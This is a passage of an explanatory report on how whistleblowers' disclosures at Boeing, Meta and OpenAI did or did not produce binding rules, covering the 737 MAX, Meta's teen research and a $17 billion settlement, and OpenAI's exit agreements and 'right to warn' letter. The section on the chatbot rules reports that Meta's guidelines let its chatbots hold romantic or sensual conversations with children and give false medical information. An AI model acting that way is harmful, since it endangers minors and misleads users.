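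The cause of the sensor failure in the Ethiopian crash is more disputed. In their final report of December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators blamed electrical faults that they traced to the plane's manufacture. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor. If the Ethiopian investigators are right, Pierson's warning was much closer to the cause than the House committee believed.

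### Checking Boeing on the FAA's behalf

Congress lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who can check parts of a design on the agency's behalf. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years because it lacks the staff and specialist knowledge to check everything itself. In principle, this lets it concentrate on the riskiest parts of a design. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

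Boeing called the employees who did this work authorised representatives. Their position gave them standing in the looser sense, but Boeing paid them, and its managers could affect their careers. In a Boeing survey of more than 520 of these staff in November 2016, 39 per cent said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 per cent of those said it had happened more than once. Muilenburg emphasised instead that 97 per cent understood how to report such pressure. Both figures can be accurate, since an employee may know the procedure and still be afraid to use it.

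Delegation also affected which warnings reached the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which authorised representatives raised a problem inside Boeing but did not tell the agency, because no rule required them to. An FAA engineer might have asked more questions, but senior FAA managers could still overrule the agency's own specialists, as they did in Boeing's favour in a dispute about the MAX's rudder cables.

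The FAA had already tried to correct this. A settlement that took effect in January 2016 resolved 13 investigations of Boeing and barred the two most senior people in the company's delegated certification unit from advocating for Boeing. Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. The $24 million was about the profit on two MAX aircraft, by Moody's estimate. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the further penalties. The agency collected $5.4 million of those penalties in 2021.

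### AIR21

Aviation workers already had a whistleblower law, the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21), enacted in 2000. It prohibits retaliation against employees who tell their employer or the federal government about suspected violations of FAA rules or federal aviation safety law. Its original text covered airlines and their contractors, so lawyers could dispute whether it protected everyone at an aircraft manufacturer.

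Under AIR21, a worker has 90 days to complain to OSHA, half the time that Sarbanes-Oxley allows. The worker must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer can win if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The remedies are reinstatement, back pay, compensation for other losses and legal fees, and OSHA can order reinstatement while the employer appeals. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, AIR21 does not let a worker take a delayed case to federal court and ask for a jury.

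AIR21 whistleblower cases can last for years. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, filed a complaint in January 2017 and was still giving evidence in it when he died in March 2024.

AIR21 would have done little to get Ewbank and Pierson heard. Pierson retired voluntarily, so he had no dismissal to contest, and the law does not require a chief executive or a board to answer a letter. Ewbank's original proposal addressed a danger that broke no law, and AIR21 does not cover warnings of that kind. No FAA rule required synthetic airspeed on the 737, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX complied with the regulations when the agency certified it.

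### New duties after the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and did not let it carry passengers again until Boeing had changed MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly. Congress then passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. It created several binding obligations:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew, including how it might fail.
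- The FAA must approve the individual employees who check designs on its behalf. Supervisors may not interfere with their work, and the company may not stop them from talking to the FAA.
- Large manufacturers must run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards, with a confidential channel for employees' reports.
- AIR21 now expressly covers aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers.

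The disclosure rule would have required Boeing to explain MCAS to the FAA in detail. The rule on talking to the FAA lets authorised representatives bypass their managers, but they still have to choose to do so.

In December 2022 Congress passed a law that came closer to what Ewbank had wanted. It requires the whole MAX fleet to have an additional, calculated check on angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. The deadline for new aircraft is one year after the 737 MAX 10, the largest version, is certified, and the deadline for aircraft already in service is three years after.

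The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA, because two of its technical pilots had misled the agency about MCAS. The charge did not cover Boeing's decision to leave out synthetic airspeed. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, and the department deferred the prosecution. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 after the two sides reached a new agreement.

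### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the panel so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had recorded the job.

Less than three weeks later, the FAA said it would not let Boeing increase MAX production above 38 aircraft a month. In February it gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems. Boeing's plan, submitted in May, promised more training, simpler work instructions and closer checks on suppliers. It also set measures of the factory's condition for the FAA to monitor, such as the hours staff spent redoing faulty work. Boeing wrote the plan itself, but could not treat it as an ordinary voluntary commitment while the FAA controlled how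 many aircraft it could build.

Three months after the accident, on 17 April 2024, Pierson and Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer at Boeing, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Salehpour alleged that workers had left unsafe gaps between sections of the 787's body, and that managers had threatened and transferred him for objecting. Boeing called the claims about the 787's structure inaccurate, and said that extensive testing and the inspection of nearly 700 aircraft in service had found no sign of fatigue. It also said that it strictly prohibited retaliation.

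David Calhoun, by then Boeing's chief executive, appeared before the subcommittee in June. He had been on the board that did not answer Pierson's letters. When senators asked about retaliation against whistleblowers, he acknowledged that it happened at the company. This did not show that Salehpour was right about the 787, since a company can retaliate against an employee whose technical complaint is mistaken.

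### Boeing in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations around the time of the door-plug accident. It also alleged that a Boeing employee had pressured a member of the delegated unit to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Congress had prohibited such interference almost three years before the period of the violations began. Also in September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors.

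Boeing raised 737 MAX production to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that the FAA lifted its limit at that point, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* reports that a cap of 42 was still in force in May 2026. In both accounts, Boeing completed an FAA review that month before moving towards 47.

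The FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, as OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026) reported. Boeing (2026) lists an enhanced angle-of-attack system among the aircraft's safety features. Under the 2022 law, the approval also set a deadline of October 2029 for older MAX aircraft to receive the additional check. A month later, Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could begin deliveries from a new assembly line and speed up production, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

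### Did the warnings or the accidents change the rules?

The production limit is the clearest measure to compare with Pierson's warnings, because he had asked for something similar. In 2018 he asked Boeing to stop the production line, and from 2019 he asked the FAA to investigate the factory. The FAA interviewed him and more than a dozen employees at Renton, but imposed no limit. After the panel blew out in 2024, the FAA limited production within 19 days. The missing paperwork fits Pierson's warning that staff were bypassing procedures, so he was probably right about the factory. His testimony may have helped the FAA see a pattern sooner in 2024, but the accident better explains the limit and the plan that followed.

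The 2020 law also passed mainly because of the crashes. Before them, the FAA kept handing more work to Boeing despite years of objections from its inspector general and the unions representing its engineers. Insiders had more influence on the law's contents. A whistleblower gave the House committee the 2016 survey, and the ban on interference addresses the pressure the survey measured. The rule on disclosing automatic flight controls draws more on what investigators learned about MCAS from company records. The committee obtained some 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and it could demand records that no employee had leaked.

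Ewbank has the strongest claim to have influenced a specific technical requirement, the additional check on angle of attack. He had argued for a related system in 2014 and told the Senate about it in 2020. But European regulators had also pressed Boeing for an additional source of angle-of-attack data, and Congress might have listened to them even if he had said nothing. The FAA grounded the MAX because a second aircraft had crashed in much the same way as the first, not because of either man's warnings.

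Boeing must have a confidential reporting channel, but it runs the channel itself. None of the duties at Boeing resembles the Millstone order, which required an outside body to oversee how that company treated employees' concerns.

Accidents also distort the record of warnings. After a crash, investigators search the company's files and find the people who predicted trouble. Aircraft that never crash don't get a search like the one that collected 600,000 pages on the 737 MAX, so there is no comparable count of the warnings at Boeing that were mistaken or that managers acted on before anyone was hurt.

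## Meta: leaked documents on teenagers and on chatbots

Congress obtained Boeing's records by demanding them after two crashes, but an employee leaked the internal research at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied it before she left in May 2021, when the company was still called Facebook. Four years later, Reuters obtained Meta's rules for its AI chatbots.

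Meta needed no government approval comparable to a reactor licence or an aircraft certificate, so US officials who read the documents had nothing to suspend. They had to find a law the company might have broken, and the state officials who sued relied heavily on laws against deceiving consumers.

### What Haugen copied and who received it

Haugen had worked on civic integrity, which included the company's efforts against political misinformation. She lost confidence in the company when it broke up her team soon after the 2020 US election. She later released tens of thousands of pages, including research on Instagram and teenage girls, according to CNN's *Facebook whistleblower testifies company ‘is operating in the shadows’*. *Whistleblower to Senate*, a news report on her testimony, notes that many of the documents were on platforms open to every employee.

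Frances Haugen told the Senate that Facebook had repeatedly misled the public about what its own research revealed, including on children's safety (EPIC, *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower*, 2021). The three recipients she chose had different powers to respond. The Wall Street Journal could check the documents and publish them, which it began doing in September 2021. Congress could question executives and change the law, and the SEC could investigate whether Facebook had deceived its investors.

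The choice also affected her legal protection, because Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley can protect a report to the SEC but are little help to someone who goes to a newspaper. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two Boeing auditors who had given information to a reporter. Haugen had already resigned when the Journal published, so Facebook could no longer fire her.

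The SEC complaints have had the least visible effect. No enforcement case against Meta based on them is publicly known.

### What the research on teenagers showed

The Journal's best-known quotation came from a 2019 company slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook objected that the figure described only girls who had already reported body-image problems. In the survey behind a similar slide, about 32 per cent of that group said Instagram made them feel worse, 22 per cent said it made them feel better, and the rest said it had no effect.

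Suppose 40 of every 100 girls in a survey have body-image problems. If a third of those 40 say Instagram makes the problem worse, that is about 13 girls in 100, whereas a third of all the girls would be about 33.

Facebook also pointed out that the survey had asked about 12 problems. On the other 11, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Some of the other research involved only about 40 teenagers. The company published two of the slide decks at the end of September 2021 and added notes disputing some of its researchers' headings.

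These objections weaken the claim that Facebook had proved Instagram harmful. The researchers had asked teenagers how they thought the app affected them, and had no comparison group of similar teenagers who did not use it. A girl may blame Instagram for sadness that has another cause, or fail to notice a real effect, so the answers do not show that Instagram was harmless either.

A claim of deception needs less proof, because it depends on whether the company had reason for concern and told the public something else. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told Congress that the research he had seen suggested social apps could benefit mental health. That August, two senators asked Facebook for its findings on teenagers, and the company's reply left out the studies Haugen had copied.

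The company also attacked Haugen's qualifications. Its spokeswoman Lena Pietsch said Haugen had testified more than six times that she had not worked on the subject. That was a fair reason to doubt Haugen's interpretation of the slides, but it did not change what the company's own researchers had written in them.

### From the newspaper to the courts

Facebook's first response, two weeks after the Journal's series began, was to voluntarily pause work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. In May, the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of 44 states and territories had already asked the company to drop the plan, so the leak strengthened an existing campaign.

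A group of attorneys general opened an investigation in November 2021. It followed newspaper reports, first in the Journal, that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers, according to Associated Press' *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026). The attorneys general themselves cited the reports of internal research when they announced it. This is the best-documented link between Haugen and what happened in court.

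In October 2023, 42 attorneys general took legal action against Meta. They alleged that it had designed addictive features and had falsely assured the public that its platforms were safe for young users, according to The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023). They also accused it of collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, in breach of a federal privacy law. Meta tried to end the federal case without a trial, but the court rejected its request in full, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (June 2026).

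Juries in two other cases reached verdicts first, in March 2026. Associated Press' *As New Mexico jury finds Meta platforms harm children* (2026) describes how New Mexico's investigators posed as children online and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and Meta's response. The jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer law thousands of times, including by making false or misleading statements, and imposed a $375 million penalty. The next day a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that Meta's share was 70 per cent, or $4.2 million, and Google's was the rest. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts and maintained that nobody can link teenage mental health to a single app.

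Haugen's influence on these verdicts is harder to establish. New Mexico produced much of its own evidence. The Los Angeles jury considered how the apps' design had affected one person, and that could not be determined from a general survey of teenagers.

The trial of the states' federal case began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to the company as a contractor from 2019 to 2021, was one of the main witnesses. He testified that internal research found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta disclosed, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*. Meta's public reports estimated how often people saw posts that broke its rules, whereas Béjar's surveys asked users what had happened to them, so they could include an unwanted sexual message that broke no rule.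 Béjar had emailed these concerns to Zuckerberg in October 2021, on the day Haugen testified to the Senate, and by his account Zuckerberg never answered.

The states also confronted Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, with his public statements promoting "Take a Break", a feature that reminds users to stop scrolling. An internal document showed that 1.8 per cent of teenagers used it. Instagram introduced the feature in December 2021, seven months after Haugen left, so she cannot have copied this document. Her leak helped start the investigation, but the states had to gather much of the trial evidence themselves.

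### What the settlement requires

Meta and the states stopped the trial in its second week. They filed a *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) on 26 August, and the judge approved the deal the same day, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*. A consent judgment is an agreement that a court adopts as its own order, so its terms bind Meta.

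California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms:

- Users under 18 get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either limit.
- Meta may not show them how many likes a post has received, and must offer them a feed that no algorithm has personalised.
- Meta must answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.
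- An independent auditor will check compliance and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general.
- Meta may not make false or misleading statements about its safety features.

The ban on misleading statements comes closest to Haugen's complaint. The National Law Review points out that the attorneys general can now enforce it directly, without proving a separate breach of consumer law each time.

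Meta expects to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met, including similar deals with its competitors. Even the higher figure averages $1.7 billion a year, less than one per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The time limits may matter more, because Meta earns less from advertising when people spend less time on its apps. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reported that some limits will also tighten if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, with the two-hour limit falling to one hour.

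The sum includes about $459 million for state claims over Cambridge Analytica, eight years after Christopher Wylie's disclosures about that firm.

The federal case covered 29 states, but the wider agreement resolved the claims of 47, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026). A separate agreement with Texas brought the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Florida and New Mexico stayed out of the wider agreement. Florida said it would go to trial, and New Mexico has won a further $567 million to reduce the harm its jury found.

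Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement created binding obligations without a finding that Meta had deceived the public about the research Haugen copied.

### Laws in Britain and the European Union

Online safety laws in Britain and the EU were well under way before Haugen spoke out, though their supporters often credit her. The British government published its draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, with duties to protect children and fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, including risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for researchers.

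In October 2021 she gave evidence to the British parliamentary committee examining the draft, and the committee drew on her testimony in its report that December. The Act became law two years later. If children are likely to use a service, the Act requires the service to assess and reduce the risks to them. A study like the one on the 2019 slide would be relevant to such an assessment. But the draft already required risk assessments before she testified, so her testimony does not explain why the duty exists.

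Haugen also addressed the European Parliament in November 2021. The final EU law, agreed the following April, includes a ban the Commission had not proposed, on advertising to minors based on profiling. Members of the Parliament had campaigned against such advertising before she appeared. She may have helped them win, but the order of events does not prove it.

In the United States, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who had led the hearing where Haugen testified, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The states obtained their consent judgment under laws already in force before Haugen copied any documents.

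### The chatbot rules

The second leak appeared on 14 August in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025). Jeff Horwitz, who had worked with Haugen on the Journal's series, wrote the story. Reuters did not name its source.

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that it defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's chatbots. He considered such documents among the best available guides to how an AI system is meant to behave. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, the rules permitted a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but not to describe sexual actions to a child in roleplay. The Decoder's *Meta's leaked chatbot rules align with the company's push* (2025) adds that the permitted examples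 included compliments on an eight-year-old's appearance. Other passages allowed false medical information and racist arguments.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them, according to a Reuters report carried by Global News. Quartz's *Attorneys general tell AI companies to protect kids* reported that Meta called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". That explanation is hard to reconcile with the approval process, because Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had all approved the rules. Several departments would have had to miss the passages when reviewing the 200-page document.

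The Journal had reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots held sexual conversations with users, including children, and 28 attorneys general had complained to the company in May. The leaked rules showed that Meta had approved some of this conduct in writing, so not all of it was a failure of safeguards. The leak did not show how often chatbots had such conversations.

### Which responses bound Meta

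| Date in 2025 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Meta removed the passages | None. Meta could restore them |
| 15 August | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and asked Meta for documents | None from the letter alone. Compulsion would require a subpoena |
| 25 August | 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies | None, though they threatened to use existing laws |
| Late August | Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | None. This was a voluntary commitment |
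| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to supply information | Binding, but only as a duty to answer |

The attorneys general cited the leak's "recent revelations" about Meta as their reason for writing, and also sent the letter to other developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. TechSpot's *44 attorneys general warn AI firms* notes that the letter named no specific penalties. It could still be used in a later case as evidence of what the companies knew.

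The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked the companies how they tested their chatbots, limited children's use and told parents about the risks. Meta had to reply, but the order did not require it to change its chatbots. It is unclear whether the leak prompted the order, because families had also sued Character.AI and OpenAI over teenagers' suicides, and both were among the seven companies that received it.

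The 2026 consent judgment does not obviously fill the gap. None of the terms that California's attorney general listed mentions chatbots.

Meta may have a weaker legal defence for its chatbots than for its social networks. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material is different from producing it. If courts accept that distinction, the leaked rules could become evidence of how Meta chose to design its own product.

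### California's companion-chatbot law

California's SB 243 looks like the leak's clearest legal result. Its sponsors sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom four weeks after the Reuters report, and some press coverage described it as partly a response to Meta's rules. Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

But State Senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill in January 2025, more than six months before the leak, and the state Senate had passed it in June. The death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, played a much larger part in the debate than the leak did, and his mother campaigned for the bill.

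The law's requirements also do not closely match what the leak revealed. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Meta's rules had already prohibited sexual descriptions in roleplay with a child. The outrage was over romantic talk that stopped short of sexual description, and SB 243 does not expressly forbid such talk. The leak may have won the bill some votes, but the bill did not originate with it.

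SB 243 creates a binding obligation. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, a right that neither leak gave them.

### Why documents carry more weight than testimony

Pietsch could dismiss Haugen as someone who had not worked on children's safety. A company has more trouble dismissing its own researchers, or rules its lawyers approved. If the only evidence is a former employee's memory, the dispute is likely to be about that person's honesty and expertise.

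US courts usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof that it is true. But one side in a case can use a statement that the other side's employee made about their work while employed there. A state can therefore use an internal Meta report against Meta if it shows the report is genuine. Meta confirmed to Reuters before publication that the chatbot rules were genuine.

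A leaked document also helps investigators request further evidence. An official who knows a study's title and date can demand the full version, the underlying data and the emails about it. A general request for "research on teenagers" gives the company more room to decide which documents qualify.

The chatbot rules were stronger evidence about Meta's policy than Haugen's slides because they showed what the company had decided to allow. The slides showed what some researchers had found, which managers might never have read or might have disputed. The rules did not, however, include any measurement of harm.

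Documents can still mislead when someone chooses which ones to release. Haugen decided what to copy, the Journal decided what to quote, and the most striking sentence about body image was repeated more widely than the table behind it. Facebook was also selective, publishing two slide decks with its own notes rather than all of the research.

Leaks may also change what companies write down. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that, after Haugen's disclosures, the company's lawyers had restricted research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. If lawyers supervise a study, the company can try to keep it out of court as privileged legal advice. *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge in the states' case, on the day she approved the settlement, raised concerns about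 how Meta was handling that privilege.

The auditor may reduce this problem, because it can request records that neither a leaker nor the company has selected. Meta and a committee of the states will jointly choose the auditor, which will publish summaries of its reports. But its job is to check the measures in the judgment, so a Meta researcher who finds a new danger that those measures don't cover may still have to decide whether to copy the documents that show it.

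## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn", 2024

Haugen was free to criticise Facebook after she left, but OpenAI tried to prevent that kind of criticism by contract. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company and warned them that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Vox exposed the contracts that month, and within a week OpenAI began releasing people from them.

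### How OpenAI used vested equity

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that gave them a share of the company's future profits. Employees earned the units gradually and in principle owned each one once it had "vested". People at start-ups treat vested equity much like salary they have already received, according to a Vox story reposted by North County Cruisers.

The terms attached to the units gave OpenAI a way to take them back. Departing employees had to sign a "general release", which at most companies is a promise not to sue over the job. A termination letter that Vox obtained, and that Hasnain quotes, gave them 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested units. The document OpenAI then sent them also banned criticism of the company for life and made it a breach even to admit that the ban existed, according to the passage of Vox's report that Willison (2024) reproduces. An employee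 could therefore accept the terms on joining without seeing the ban until they left.

In two cases that Vox examined, the exit papers expired after seven days. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from its tender offers, occasional sales in which investors buy units from employees. A private company's equity has no public market, so someone excluded from those sales might own valuable units for years without being able to sell them.

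The threat could work even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's units. Suppose a departing employee holds units worth $2 million and thinks there is a one in ten chance the company will cancel them. Refusing to sign then costs $200,000 on average, while signing means giving up only the freedom to make criticisms the employee may never want to make. The secrecy clause also made it harder to ask people who had already left what had happened to them.

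Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He said he had given up equity worth at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, The Decoder reported. Press reports valued the equity at about $1.7 million. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but a confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still limited what he could reveal.

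### From Vox's report to the release

Kelsey Piper's first report appeared in Vox on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back vested equity and would not take it from people who refused to sign an exit agreement. In the same statement, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. In a message to staff that also leaked, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

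Vox published the documents on 22 May. Kwon had signed the termination letter with the 60-day limit. Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held the units, and those papers gave OpenAI broad power to cancel the units. Gizmodo concluded that the leak suggested Altman had known about this power. His signature proves only that he approved the papers, since executives sign long documents without reading them closely. But he was responsible for the clause even if he had not read it.

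On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released them from their non-disparagement obligations, unless OpenAI had promised not to criticise them either. The company removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

OpenAI backed down much faster than Boeing or Meta did in the earlier cases. One reason is that the contracts put the pay of every current employee at risk, including those with no worries about safety, and Vox's sources described a firestorm inside the company. Another is that OpenAI could back down without paying any money or delaying a product.

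It was harder to tell who had received the release. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from the weeks that followed, pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed their release. People still bound by the old agreement could not say so, so the post proposed treating silence as a clue that someone was still bound. Silence is a weak clue, because a former employee may be free to speak but not want to.

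### The complaint to the SEC

The release did not settle whether the agreements had been lawful. In a letter of 1 July 2024 written on their behalf, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, to enforce the agency's rules against OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They had already filed a formal complaint.

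They relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which the agency adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. It prohibits anyone from taking any action to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement for that purpose breaks the rule, and so does threatening to enforce one. The letter made four allegations about OpenAI's agreements:

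- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity would be a weak defence to these allegations. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR for the wording of a confidentiality statement, although it knew of no employee whom the wording had stopped from contacting the agency. Being privately held would not help OpenAI either. *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (Luskin, 2024) reported the complainants' side's argument that the rules cover private companies too. In 2023, the SEC had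 fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, under the same rule.

OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Senator Chuck Grassley was not satisfied with this general assurance and asked Altman for the new wording and how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). Any such requests would suggest that staff thought they needed permission. Altman wrote publicly on the same day, 1 August, that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees in May.

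The SEC has not announced any case against OpenAI over the agreements. The agency investigates in private and can drop a complaint without explaining why, so the lack of an announcement does not clear the company. It usually has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it could still act on agreements from 2024.

Any penalty for OpenAI might be small. In May 2026 the SEC fined the retailer Foot Locker $148,000, or $1,000 for each of the 148 former employees who had signed agreements giving up whistleblower rewards, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The law firm notes that many earlier penalties were much larger. JPMorgan, for example, paid $18 million in January 2024 over agreements with clients. At Foot Locker's rate, 500 agreements would cost OpenAI $500,000, less than a third of what Kokotajlo reportedly stood to lose.

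Rule 21F-17 would also have solved only part of the problem. It covers only communication with the SEC, whereas the exit agreements most clearly prohibited public criticism.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders. The other two were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, who used to work there. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

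OpenAI had recently broken up its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compared the letter with Haugen's disclosures and with the dispute at Google over the firing of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher. The article described a pattern in which a company dissolves a team that raises concerns and then says the team's work is everyone's responsibility.

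The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. Companies will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. Companies will support open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
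4. Companies will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The letter's most disputed demand was a right to publish confidential information. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that the field needed some protection for whistleblowers but objected that such disclosures could be dangerous even when well meant. He thought the letter would let safety staff reveal secrets on their own judgment, and that colleagues would stop trusting them. Publishing a test report that describes how a model helped plan a cyberattack, for example, could both warn the public and help an attacker.

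The signatories had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one. But the letter did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. The company would have little protection against a hasty leak if the employee decided, but could always claim that its process worked if it made the decision itself.

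Researchers would face less of a conflict if they could give the full report to an independent expert body bound to secrecy, which could check the danger without publishing the attack. The letter's second principle asked for such a body, but this request has had less attention than the dispute over leaks.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line. It had introduced the hotline in April 2024, before Vox's report, so this was not a concession to the signatories. In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, a three-page document. On 12 January 2026 it replaced this with a 13-page version, the Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026).

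The policy applies to employees, interns, agents, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. It mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires companies to protect them. The "right to warn" letter had asked for a channel open to former employees everywhere.

Under OpenAI's policy, people may report two kinds of problem, which the company handles differently. *Misconduct* covers breaches of the law or company policy, such as fraud, harassment and intentional violations of AI safety policies. An *AI safety concern* is a good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. The policy's examples include weak safeguards, gaps in testing before a launch and new risks from a model's capabilities. The policy therefore covers dangers that break no law, which most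 whistleblower statutes leave out.

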